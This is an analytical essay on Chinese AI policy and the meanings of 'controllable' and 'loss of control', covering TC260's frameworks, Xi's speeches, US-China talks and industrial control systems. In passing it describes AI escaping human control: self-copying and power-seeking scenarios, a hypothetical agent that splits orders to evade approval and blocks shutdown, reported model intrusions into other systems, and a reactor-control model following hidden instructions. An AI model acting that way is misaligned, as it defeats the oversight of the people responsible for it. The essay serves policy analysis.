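In its Third Plenum decision of July 2024, the Central Committee listed AI safety beside disaster relief, food and drug safety and early warning of biological risks. The official English version of the clause reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as establishing a system for supervising and regulating AI safety. In the other fields listed, officials inspect producers, watch for early signs of trouble and prepare for emergencies, so the Party presumably wanted similar work on AI. But the clause does not describe the danger or use the word "controllable".

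An article in the People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, was more specific a few weeks later. The writer stressed the risks of large models, called for research into "frontier safety technology", and wanted advanced technology for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models", in Sheehan's translation. The State Council had applied "controllable" to AI's development and uses in 2017, but here it applies to a kind of model, and engineers are to achieve it through research. The phrase could still include censorship, since engineers also control what a model outputs. Sheehan thinks the article pointed to the dangers that Western researchers discuss under AI safety, which is the more natural reading of "frontier". But a newspaper article has much less authority than a plenum decision, and he calls the overall picture mixed.

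Chinese scientists had been pressing the subject for months. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Peng, head of the model developer Zhipu, signed a statement in Beijing with Western scientists on red lines for developers of frontier AI. At a summit in Seoul that May, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sheehan notes that academics have more influence on AI policy in China than in the United States, where company executives dominate the debate. But China's leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the Americans, and policy advisers often repeated a Party saying that failure to develop is the greatest threat to security.

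### From Framework 1.0 to Framework 2.0

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the committee divided risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself and include bias, data leaks and models that nobody can explain. Application risks include deepfakes and help with making weapons. Derivative risks are indirect effects on society, such as job losses, heavy electricity use and students who rely on AI too much to think for themselves. This last group also includes an extreme case in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control.

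The scenario is therefore older than some accounts suggest. Geopolitechs lists the category of derivative risks in both versions, although *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article on the second version, reports that TC260 introduced the category only then. In 2025, TC260 described the scenario more fully and added a principle that addresses it and specific measures against it.

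TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The framework does not rule out a sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence in the future, after which a system might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and eventually compete with humans for control. A laboratory can test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, but there is no accepted test for self-awareness. A system could also do most of what the framework describes without being conscious.

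TC260's new principle is 可信应用、防范失控, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". In the sentence under it, which Tsinghua CISS quotes in full in its glossary, TC260 calls for basic rules for trustworthy AI that cover technical protection, value alignment (价值对齐) and joint governance. TC260 also says that the technology should evolve in a "safe, reliable and controllable" way, that people must strictly guard against loss-of-control risks (失控风险) that threaten human survival and development, and that AI must always remain under human control.

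Xi's 2018 speech used the same formula alongside references to national security and the interests of the people. In the 2025 sentence, it appears between value alignment and a threat to human survival, so "controllable" must at least include people's ability to control a machine.

| Subject | Framework 1.0 (September 2024) | Framework 2.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI escaping human control | An extreme case among the derivative risks | A sequence that starts with a leap in intelligence |
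| Principle on loss of control | None | "Trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" |
| Rules for trustworthy AI | None | An appendix that begins with human control |
| Ways to stop a system | General countermeasures only | Circuit breakers and one-click control |
| Advice to developers, providers and users | General | More than 30 measures, arranged by stage of a system's life |
| Open-weight models | No authoritative discussion of their risks | Warnings about spreading flaws and "malicious models" |

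*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the most important rule in the appendix, which calls for a human control system at "critical stages" so that people keep the final power to decide. For "extreme situations", TC260 suggests circuit breakers and one-click control. A circuit breaker usually stops a system automatically when some measurement passes a limit, while one-click control leaves the decision to a person. If a program trades shares within thousandths of a second, a supervisor would press the button too late, but a circuit breaker could work in time. Another machine would then decide to stop the program, although people would have set the limit beforehand.

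Developers should also test their models regularly for potential loss-of-control risks. During development, they should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version. They should check other companies' tools for weaknesses before deployment and keep logs during operation. Emergency teams should keep incidents from growing. An engineer could apply these instructions much more easily than the 2021 sentence on keeping AI under human control. But they still lack thresholds, and the drafters leave others to decide which stages are critical and which situations are extreme.

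The measures are weakest for open-weight models. TC260 warns that a flaw in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can retrain it for their own purposes. It proposes only to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. Neither a circuit breaker nor a developer's stop button would work on a copy that someone else has downloaded.

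Framework 2.0 isn't binding, and it may be aimed partly at foreigners, since it has an official English translation. But Sheehan and Singer think its main audience was Chinese. The CAC had it released during China's annual cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later. TC260 had also turned to practical standards within four months of publishing the first version. Ten days after releasing the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The grades are to depend on a system's level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its use. A grade based on intelligence could draw regulators' attention to a powerful model even if its answers were politically harmless.

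Chinese commentators considered the change important. The cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing wrote that the drafters had brought existential risks into policy. In a commentary published on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described a "major leap" from simply preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. Wang said the framework should protect humanity's long-term survival as well as the older concerns of national security and social stability.

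### A definition with two dimensions

TC260 described how people might lose control of AI, but it did not define "loss of control" (失控). Li Qiang, a scholar of military law who has the same name as China's premier, tried to define it for a working group at Tsinghua University's security centre. In an entry dated 28 December 2025, he found that Chinese writers had no settled definition of the term when applied to AI. They generally used it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depended on what they meant by control.

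Li therefore began with 控制 (control), which in ordinary Chinese means steering or mastering something so that it stays within bounds. He took from a 2024 work on command and control the idea that a controller must be able to assess a thing clearly and correct its course. On this view, an AI system is out of control if it cannot operate according to the goals that humans expect, or if humans cannot effectively supervise its operation and intervene.

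Because of the "or", either failure is enough. For example, a delivery company might have an AI agent buy cardboard boxes. It wants strong boxes at a fair price and requires a manager to approve large orders.

| What the agent does | Follows the company's aims | Staff can supervise and intervene | Out of control under Li's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys good boxes, records every order and stops when told | Yes | Yes | No |
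| Buys the cheapest boxes, which burst, but staff see the orders and cancel them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Buys good boxes from a copy of itself on an outside server that staff cannot see or shut down | Yes | No | Yes |
| Splits large orders to avoid the manager's approval and blocks attempts to switch it off | No | No | Yes |

Li's definition is broad enough to include the bursting boxes, which most people would blame on a badly programmed agent and quickly fix. The copy on the outside server is more worrying, even though every box it buys is good, because the company could do nothing if the agent changed its behaviour. A regulator who used Li's definition would also need a way to measure how serious a failure is.

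The definition also leaves open whose aims count. A chatbot that frankly answers a question about Chinese history may be doing what its user wants but the CAC forbids. Officials could call it out of control in Li's first sense, even though it would be easy to switch off.

Li also quotes a narrower definition from a Chinese white paper on the safety of AI agents. It defines "behavioural loss of control" as an agent leaving its preset course, because of a badly matched objective, failed management of resources or drift as it evolves, with unpredictable physical consequences. The purchasing agent would not meet this definition if it only wasted money, because that harm is not physical.

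Li, a lawyer, suggests borrowing two tests that courts use in international law to decide whether a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group or individual. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds, trains or equips the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. By analogy, the delivery company has overall control of its agent because it equipped the agent and planned its work. It doesn't have effective control over the splitting of orders, because nobody told the agent to split them. Effective control, the stricter test, suits AI agents badly because companies use them to avoid giving an order for every step.

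### Which speech first tied 失控 to AI

Tsinghua CISS posted Li's entry on its website on 20 January 2026. Xi spoke to provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School the same day. Xinhua's readout that day does not mention AI by name, but according to the consultancy Trivium China, Xinhua disclosed four days later that the balance between AI's development and its security risks had been a prominent subject.

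Xi warned that China must not let AI "spiral out of control", according to state media cited in a New York Times report that The Star reprinted as *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). The report dates the speech only to late January, but it also includes Xi's description of an "epoch-making" technological revolution. *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) dates that description to 20 January, so the two articles evidently refer to the same speech.

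*Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published the text of that speech on 30 April. In it Xi says that AI has promoted development in many ways and has also brought "some latent hazards" (一些潜在隐患). The text does not contain the word 失控. It also lacks the comparison of AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet that the New York Times reported, so it apparently leaves out part of what Xi said about AI. He may have used 失控 in the missing part, or "spiral out of control" may translate some other expression.

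On 30 January, ten days after the Party School speech, the Politburo held a study session on industries of the future. The readout, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), says only that officials should guard against "related risks" (相关风险). In the full speech, published in *Qiushi* about four months later, Xi asks officials to prepare for new kinds of risk and lists 技术失控 ("technology getting out of control") first, before ethical failures and the misuse of data.

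He was speaking about several technologies. The session covered quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces, 6G networks and embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines. AI was probably still prominent in his mind. To deal with the risks, he asked for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and he asked for the same three in a July speech devoted to AI. He had already called for laws and risk monitoring at the Politburo's session on AI in April 2025 (translated in CSET 2025).

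On 8 July 2026, Xi told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). Trivium interpreted this as a shift from thinking that AI might go wrong to thinking that it is going wrong.

Nine days later he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he made four points, the second about safety. He called for AI to be a "trusted tool" (可信工具) for humanity, warned of "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) and repeated that AI must always be under human control. Near the end he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control (失控), which here can only refer to AI.

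| Date of speech or document | Chinese text | Wording of the danger | Does it tie 失控 to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | 失控风险, "loss-of-control risks" | Yes |
| 20 January 2026 | Readout, same day | AI not mentioned by name | No |
| 20 January 2026 | *Qiushi*, April | 潜在隐患, "latent hazards" | No |
| 30 January 2026 | Readout, next day | 相关风险, "related risks" | No |
| 30 January 2026 | *Qiushi*, about four months later | 技术失控, "technology getting out of control" | Partly, among other technologies |
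| 17 July 2026 | World AI Conference speech | 防范失控, "forestall loss of control" | Yes |

Of these texts, Framework 2.0 was the first to connect 失控 directly with AI, ten months before Xi did so in his July speech in Shanghai. That speech was the first time Xi himself made the connection, which agrees with what Arcesati wrote in DigiChina, unless he said 失控 at the Party School half a year earlier. If he did, he said it to an audience of officials, and the Party left those words out of the published speech.

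The phrase about loss of control reached Xi's speeches after TC260 had published it, much as the 2021 wording on human control passed from an expert committee to his 2023 Initiative. Summaries of his speeches do not yet consistently include it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the official English readout of the July speech, keeps the demand that AI always be under human control but omits the sentence on loss of control.

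Xi kept the older meanings in Shanghai. Directly after asking for human control, he urged countries to oppose the overuse of "national security" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American trade restrictions. He also used the formula "safe, reliable and controllable" to describe what China's laws, policies and ethical norms should achieve at home. In 2023 China's UN ambassador had compared AI to a wild horse that might run away. Xi compared it to a thoroughbred (千里马) that should run both fast and steadily, a gentler image that leaves more room for economic growth.

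### Agents and binding rules

Agents were a main theme of the Shanghai conference. Loss of control is a more practical problem for them than for chatbots because agents take actions as well as answer questions. The CAC published an initiative on the global governance of AI agents there. According to Johanna Costigan in DigiChina, one section is about "respecting diverse governance models". That section protects each government's freedom to control agents in its own way, a concern about sovereignty also found in Xi's 2023 Initiative.

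Samm Sacks, who had testified on the banking rules in 2015, attended the smaller forums on how to govern agents and came away with several open questions. One was whether an agent should have legal status and be liable for what it does. Another was whether a humanoid robot should carry an identity number from the factory to the end of its life, so that it can be monitored in real time. A third was whether agents from different countries will be able to work together, and under whose technical standards. The answers would give control to different people. With liability rules, an injured customer would know whom to sue, while an identity number would mostly help the authorities follow the robot.

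China's binding rules did not yet reflect the new language about loss of control. Early in 2026 Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the New York Times, in the article reprinted by The Star, that China's rules focused more on controlling information and protecting data than did a new California law, which requires companies to plan for an AI system that exceeds human control. Regulators did respond to visible physical harm. They slowed their approval of self-driving technology after three students died in a March 2025 crash while using the assisted-driving mode of a Xiaomi car.

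After Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted in DigiChina that the government would test more models before release and limit what Chinese developers may publish. But she did not think China was ready to give up openness, because Xi had made it the first of his four points and encouraged open-source AI. Any rule that lets people stop a dangerous model at once will be hard to reconcile with that openness.

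### The talks with the United States

American and Chinese officials planned to discuss AI in September 2026, after a summit between Xi and Donald Trump in May and before Xi's visit to the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to talk directly about losing control of AI and about slowing its development. It also mentioned a conflicting report that the AI talks would not happen.

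In the advance statements the report quotes, neither side mentions AI escaping human control. The Americans wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and to cooperate in monitoring AI-enabled cyberattacks. They also suggested that companies in both countries "police themselves". These measures address people misusing AI, much like TC260's worry about terrorists learning to make weapons.

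A post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, stated two conditions for talks with the United States, which observers widely took to be the government's own. The talks should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should show that its rules bind its own companies, starting with Anthropic. The first condition would let China discuss dangerous models without accepting American limits on chips. It reflects the same fear of foreign restrictions that shaped the phrase "independent and controllable". The post also suggested joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This could cover loss of control, depending on which capabilities the two governments chose.

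In July OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that internal models had broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Helen Toner of CSET called the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center for American Progress wanted the American delegation to open with a technical briefing on it. This was sensible advice, because two governments can examine an incident together without first agreeing on a definition of loss of control. Chinese writers define the term in many different ways, as Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted.

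The think tank also guessed that the Party worries less about its own laboratories, which it believes it can manage, than about an American company releasing a dangerous model in haste. The report gives no direct evidence for this. If the guess is right, the model the Party fears would not be "controllable" in either the oldest or the newest sense, since neither China nor the American company could control it.

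### What Xi means by it

DigiChina's contributors disagreed about how to interpret the July speech. Rebecca Arcesati didn't think Xi's words or other policy signals made it clear that China's leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims that people intend. She took his "loss of control" to mean, roughly, AI systems that misbehave. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in the prominence Xi gave to AI's risks and in his call for an early warning system. Leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing.

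Arcesati and Lu can both be right, since Arcesati is asking which danger Xi has in mind and Lu is asking how much Xi cares about it. Lu also left open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow. MIRI goes further than either by reporting that Xi warned AI could escape human control. That is a fair reading of Xi's sentence, but he did not describe an escape or explain how one might happen.

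Arcesati did find one hint that Xi might be thinking of faults in the models themselves, in his phrase "inherent and secondary risks". The hint is weak because TC260 sorts risks in nearly the same terms, and its inherent risks are familiar faults such as bias and data leaks. It lists the scenario of AI competing with humans for control as a derivative risk, alongside unemployment. Xi's phrase therefore covers almost everything that could go wrong with AI.

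Other words in the speech are better evidence. Xi called for a "trusted" (可信) tool and for measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控), and TC260's 2025 principle combines the same two terms. Either term could appear in both texts by chance, but together with the shared terms for risk, they suggest that Xi's speechwriters knew the framework. If they did, its text is the best available guide to what they meant, and it includes value alignment and threats to human survival. This counts somewhat against Arcesati's doubt. But the overlap is evidence of what the drafters had read, not of how far Xi shares the committee's fears. And in China, "value alignment" can also mean training a model to uphold core socialist values.

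Arcesati proposed another meaning. The day before the speech, *Qiushi* published an essay in which human control includes preserving people's judgement, agency and power. In this sense, a person who can switch off a chatbot but no longer makes decisions without it would have lost control. Chinese regulators already worry about such dependence. Draft rules of December 2025 forbid designing companion chatbots to replace social interaction, and TC260 warned in Framework 2.0 that people who rely on AI may lose the ability to learn and create independently.

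The two ideas can also occur together. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, discussed both in an interview with the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, at the end of July, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. The headline was about AI's challenge to human agency. Xue called loss of control the most concerning of three kinds of risk, ahead of misuse and AI's effects on society, and said that it had already begun to emerge. He said that humanity must keep ultimate control and that AI must never reach the stage of improving itself without human engineers, because nobody could know how capable it would become. Gao Wen and his colleagues had made that argument in a technical paper in 2021, and the interview presented it to a general audience.

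Lu attributed the change to China's technical progress. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the most advanced systems as a distant problem for others. Now that the models are close to the frontier, leaders must join international debates about safety to be credible abroad. This fits the pattern that Singer and Sheehan found in earlier years, when China's leaders tightened or loosened control of AI according to how strong they thought the country was. Lu's explanation accounts less well for the experts' concern. TC260 included AI's escape from human control in its list of risks in September 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the world with its models, and Gao's paper is older still. China's technical progress probably helps to explain why Xi took up the subject in 2026, but Chinese experts had worried about it for years without that incentive.

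China's leaders also have a political reason to take the danger seriously. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI that escapes human control would also escape the Party's control. The leadership has spent decades suppressing rivals and would be unlikely to tolerate an AI that nobody controls. Xi could therefore be sincere about preventing loss of control without accepting Western theories of alignment, and he would have a further reason to insist that the people in charge of AI answer to the Party.

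Arcesati intends to watch whether the speech leads to faster research on technical safety or to tighter control of the industry. If regulators required laboratories to test unreleased models for the ability to copy themselves or resist being switched off, they would be acting on the scenario in Framework 2.0. Limits on foreigners' access to Chinese open-source models, which the press was already discussing that summer, would be harder to interpret, because the government might impose them either out of fear that nobody could recall a dangerous model or to keep valuable technology in China.

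## Controllable machines in factories and power grids

Long before companies put AI into factories and power stations, engineers called a process "controllable" if its operators could keep it within safe limits and stop it. Chinese officials use 可控 in this sense. In industrial policy they also use it for equipment that foreign suppliers cannot disable or refuse to repair, and a factory can have either kind of control without the other.

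### How a control loop works

Take an imaginary chemical reactor whose contents must stay between 75°C and 85°C. The reaction gives off heat, so cooling water flows constantly through a jacket around the vessel. Three devices form a loop:

- A sensor measures the temperature every second.
- A controller, usually a small computer, compares the reading with the set point, the temperature that the operators want (here 80°C).
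- An actuator, in this case a motorised valve, lets more or less water into the jacket.

The controller might open the valve halfway at 80°C, then open it 10 percentage points more for every degree above that and 10 points less for every degree below. At 82°C the valve would be 70% open, and the extra water would bring the temperature down. At 78°C the valve would be 30% open.

At 85°C the valve is fully open and the controller can do nothing more. If the temperature keeps rising, perhaps because a pump has failed, an alarm calls the operators. If it rises by half a degree a minute, they have 20 minutes before it reaches 95°C, when an emergency stop cuts off the supply of chemicals. The emergency stop has its own sensor and wiring, so it still works if the controller breaks down or is tampered with by an intruder.

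The operators control this process because they can see the temperature, adjust it and stop the reaction. Who made the controller matters to them only if the maker can interfere with it over the internet or refuses to replace a broken part.

### Controllability in mathematics

Control theory defines "controllable" more narrowly. Engineers describe a linear system by the equation dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x is the state, a list of n numbers that describe the system's condition, and u is the input that the controller chooses. The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, and B describes how the input affects it. The system is controllable if some choice of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. This is true exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that it has n linearly independent columns.

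A simplified version of the reactor has two states. Let x₁ be how far the contents are above their normal temperature, and x₂ how far the jacket is above its own. To keep the equations linear, suppose that the controller changes the temperature of the incoming water, u, and not the amount. With suitable units,

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u

The input acts only on the jacket, so B is the column (0, 1). Multiplying B by A gives AB = (1, −2). The matrix with these two columns has determinant 0 × (−2) − 1 × 1 = −1, which is not zero, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. The water changes the temperature of the jacket, which then changes the temperature of the contents.

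If the wall between the jacket and the contents stopped conducting heat, AB would become (0, −1). Both columns would then have zero as their first entry, and the rank would fall to 1. Cooling the jacket would no longer stop the contents from getting hotter.

A process can pass the rank test and still be unsafe. The test assumes that the controller can use any input, however large, but a real plant has a limited supply of cold water. Also, a controller that can bring the reactor to any temperature can bring it to a dangerous one.

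Chinese textbooks call this property either 能控性 or 可控性, so the vocabulary alone does not show whether officials took 可控 from control theory. The way they use the word makes a direct borrowing unlikely. They apply it to suppliers, to the development of a whole industry and even to data, and nobody has written down the matrices A and B that the control-theory definition requires for any of these. The data example comes from the industry ministry's draft *Three-Year Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of the Cybersecurity Industry* (2021), which aims to make data "visualizable, manageable, and controllable".

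### Who makes the controllers

Many factories run their control loops on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers built to survive heat and dust. In a 2018 talk, published as *Autonomous and Controllable* (2023), Zhang Ni of China's national engineering laboratory for industrial control security included PLCs among the devices that should be 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"). For Zhang, the key was that users could maintain and upgrade their devices without constraints, so that nobody could "choke" them. Zhang said that only core components needed this protection, and warned that 自主可控 is not the same as security.

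For example, a foreign PLC might hold the reactor's temperature perfectly for ten years until it breaks and the maker refuses to replace it. A Chinese PLC with a software flaw might let an intruder raise the set point to 120°C on its first day.

Beijing's economy and information technology bureau published trial rules for networked factories, *工业互联网企业网络安全分类分级防护系列规范（试行）*, that deal with both dangers. Under the rules, factories should choose maintenance companies carefully and write suppliers' security duties into contracts, to "ensure that products are 安全可控" (确保产品安全可控). They should also refuse remote servicing if they cannot make it secure. This clause is meant to protect factories from their suppliers, whatever the suppliers' nationality.

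The drafters recommend stricter measures for factories in the highest of three classes. Under the heading 自主可靠 ("independent and reliable"), they want controllers and emergency shutdown systems to be either Chinese or foreign products in which tests have found no security flaws. The factory should also be able to modify its control system and protect it against flaws by itself. For emergency shutdown systems, the clause covers origin and resistance to hackers but doesn't set the temperature at which they must act. The drafters come closer to the engineering meaning of "controllable" when they ask for backup controllers and a switch to emergency power that leaves the plant in a safe state, but they call this fault tolerance (容错), not 可控.

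The China Mobile Communications Association's *Assessment specifications for the security of industrial internet product supply chains* (2025) gives much more weight to nationality than the 2018 standard for office and server technology, which mainly covered what a supplier could do to its users. A nuclear power services firm and research institutes of China's two large grid companies helped the association, an industry body, to write the 2025 standard. It grades products from level 1, "basic substitution", to level 5, "comprehensively (全面) 自主可控". To decide whether the source of a specialised part is 安全可控, assessors look at where its maker is registered, who has invested in it and who its legal representative is.

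For software, the grade depends partly on how much of the code the developer wrote itself, from at least 30% at level 1 to at least 95% at level 5. Suppose the reactor's controller has level 4 hardware, and its software would also reach level 4 but runs on a foreign open-source operating system. The software therefore drops two levels to level 2. The hardware scores 90 points and the software 70. If experts give the hardware a weight of 60% and the software 40%, the total is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82, which is level 3.

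This calculation does not measure how well the device holds 80°C. Assessors do test whether the software works as documented and runs stably, normally for 24 hours, but every level requires this, so better control does not earn a higher grade. The grading table rules out known high-risk software flaws only from level 4 upwards. A controller with such a flaw could therefore reach level 3 for independence, which is the problem Zhang had warned about.

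### Control over the grid

Power companies use 可控 in a sense much closer to the control loop. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second, so the dispatchers who balance them must be able to turn generators up and down. Small solar installations have made this harder. According to the National Energy Administration's *《分布式光伏发电开发建设管理办法》政策解读* (2025), their capacity grew from 3.1 gigawatts in 2013 to 370 gigawatts in 2024, when they made up 11% of all generating capacity in China.

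The administration revised its rules for these installations in January 2025. New ones must meet the "four cans" (四可), according to *分布式光伏新政落地，奠定行业量质齐升基础*, a report for investors by Huajin Securities (2025). The industry lists these as observable (可观), measurable (可测), adjustable (可调) and controllable (可控). Here, "controllable" means that dispatchers can control the flow of electricity to keep the grid stable. Chinese rooftop equipment would fail this test if dispatchers could not reach it remotely, while foreign equipment with a working connection could pass.

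Dispatchers can also balance the grid by reducing demand. *人工智能与能源双向赋能 全链条重塑能源发展格局* (Zhu Lina, 2026) describes an AI "virtual power plant" in Suzhou that directly controls air conditioners, batteries and charging stations belonging to many owners. The plant cut their combined demand by 30 megawatts within five minutes.

Remote control of this kind involves both meanings of 可控. If a dispatcher can switch off thousands of devices through a connection, an intruder or a supplier with hidden access could use it to do the same. As operators gain more control over the grid, it becomes more important who else can use their controls.

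### The plans for AI in manufacturing and energy

The ministries that turned the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions into plans for particular industries seem to have preferred other adjectives to 安全可控. In CSET's English translation, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) calls for a "safe, secure, and trustworthy" approach and does not use the word "controllable".

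CSET's *Implementation Opinions* describes the energy plan of September 2025 as a spinoff of "AI Plus". The plan's Chinese text, *关于推进“人工智能+”能源高质量发展的实施意见* (2025), contains 可控 only in the names of two technologies, where it has its plain engineering sense. One is controlled nuclear fusion (可控核聚变), in which engineers hold a very hot gas in place with magnets. The other is the controllable seismic source (可控震源), a vehicle that shakes the ground to help find oil.

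The drafters used 安全可靠 ("safe and reliable") for policy aims. The same phrase appears in the opening of the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026), from the state planning commission (NDRC) and three other agencies. The government's power-system plan for 2026 to 2030, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, calls for AI throughout the industry and better cybersecurity in the systems that monitor the grid, again without using 可控.

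"Reliable" is as ambiguous as "controllable", so its use doesn't show that these officials had stopped caring about foreign suppliers. In the energy plan it mostly describes a grid that keeps running. But MIIT wants a "secure and reliable supply" of core AI technologies. The mobile communications association assesses the supply chains of servers and operating systems with a series of technical standards whose titles begin with 安全可靠 ("secure and reliable").

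Chongqing's planners applied 可控 to AI itself. A chapter of their draft plan for 2026 to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划*, is titled "Ensure that AI is safe and controllable". It covers law, risk prevention and supervision, while domestic innovation has a separate chapter. The controller here is most likely the government, as in the State Council's 2017 plan.

| Document | Wording | What should be controllable | Likeliest controller |
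|---|---|---|---|
| Trial rules for networked factories | 确保产品安全可控 | Products from suppliers | The factory |
| Mobile communications association, 2025 | 全面自主可控 | A device's hardware and software | Chinese companies |
| Solar rules, 2025 | 四可, the "four cans" | Output of solar installations | Grid dispatchers |
| "AI Plus" opinions, 2025 | 安全可控 | The spread of AI in general | Unclear |
| AI and energy opinions, 2025 | 可控核聚变, 可控震源 | Two machines | Their operators |
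| Chongqing draft | 确保人工智能安全可控 | AI | The government |

### A language model in the loop

MIIT wants China to produce 1,000 "high-level industrial intelligent agents" by 2027. It plans to build agents into machine tools and robots so that the machines can make more decisions autonomously. It also wants AI to optimise the temperature, acidity and oxygen level in bioreactors. CAICT (2026), a state research institute, predicts in *工业智能创新发展报告* that factories will eventually run with almost no human intervention. It expects agents to carry out complex decisions by themselves, helped by digital twins, which are detailed simulations of the plant that can provide more dependable analysis.

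In the imaginary reactor, a language model could read the maintenance records and suggest a new set point, leaving the decision to the operators. It could also change the set point itself while the old controller kept running the valve, or run the valve directly. The old controller follows a short formula, so engineers can work out in advance what it will do at any temperature. They cannot do this for a language model, which may produce false information, respond too late or follow an instruction that someone has hidden in the records.

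The operators' control depends more on which settings the model can change than on how clever it is. They would still have a good deal of protection if the old controller rejected any set point outside a narrow range and the model had no access to the emergency stop. But they would lose most of their control, perhaps without noticing, if the model could widen that range or turn off the alarm.

The rank test gives the same result in all these cases because A and B describe the reactor, not whatever is choosing the inputs. The test therefore cannot show whether an AI system is under human control. Checking where the equipment comes from cannot show this either, because a Chinese model running on Chinese chips could overheat the reactor as easily as a foreign one.

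MIIT addresses parts of both problems in its guidelines for manufacturers. It says companies should consider where a model comes from and how secure their suppliers are, try models out in real production, test them regularly for invented answers, and filter their inputs and outputs. MIIT also plans to explore ways of registering agents, checking their identity and managing their access. Access rules could keep an agent away from the emergency stop, but MIIT does not specify which actions need a person's approval or whether the stop must be independent of the agent. The guidelines leave China's general standards for industrial safety equipment in force but don't explain how to apply them to an agent.

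Energy officials mostly describe AI as an assistant. Wang Hongzhi, head of the National Energy Administration, gave the example of Yudian (驭电), a model that Zhu Lina reports helps draft dispatch plans for the grid. But the 2025 energy opinions also call for exploring AI in dispatch control, for mining machines that make their own decisions, and for pipelines that run with the control-room screens dark. The opinions acknowledge that the algorithms are opaque and call for research on making models explainable. They do not specify which decisions AI should only advise on and which it may control.

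The 2026 action plan may lead to clearer rules. Wang Lin reports in *人工智能与能源加速“双向奔赴”* (2026) that the plan provides for an AI testing platform and for conditions that AI must meet before energy companies use it, but does not say what the conditions will be. In May, the National Energy Administration listed 51 uses of AI for pilot projects. Applicants must be registered in China and have a clean safety record, so a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary could apply. Under *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2026), Shanghai offers up to 10 million yuan for security solutions for industrial models and agents. The clause does not specify whether these should protect agents from intruders or factories from the agents' mistakes.

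The Third Plenum grouped AI with food and drugs. If officials inspected AI as they inspect those products, an inspector at the reactor could use the association's standard to find out who owns the controller's manufacturer and how much of the code the manufacturer wrote itself. But the inspector could not learn from MIIT's guidelines whether the agent may raise the temperature limit.

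## How English translations mislead

Chinese officials use several words for control, and translators tend to translate them all as "control", so an English article about Chinese AI can use the word in five different senses. 可控 describes something that someone could control. 控制 is the everyday word for control and appears in "under human control". 管控 suggests an authority that supervises and restricts, and the State Council used it in 2017 for the power it wanted over AI's safety by 2025. Xi used 掌控, which means having something firmly in hand, when he told Party committees to dominate online ideology. 管制 is the word for American export controls.

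Translators also render 可控 as several different English words. Someone who searches English documents for "controllable" will miss the central bank's "managed anonymity" and the "manageable" military AI in China's 2021 paper for the United Nations.

Set phrases cause more trouble than single words. A Chinese official reads 自主可控 as a unit, much as English speakers read "friendly fire", and knows that it refers to self-reliance. When a translator splits the phrase into two adjectives, English readers have to guess what each one describes, and the obvious guess is often wrong.

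### The Politburo readout of April 2025

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture, and Xi spoke afterwards. The state news agency Xinhua published a readout, and its Chinese text uses 可控 twice.

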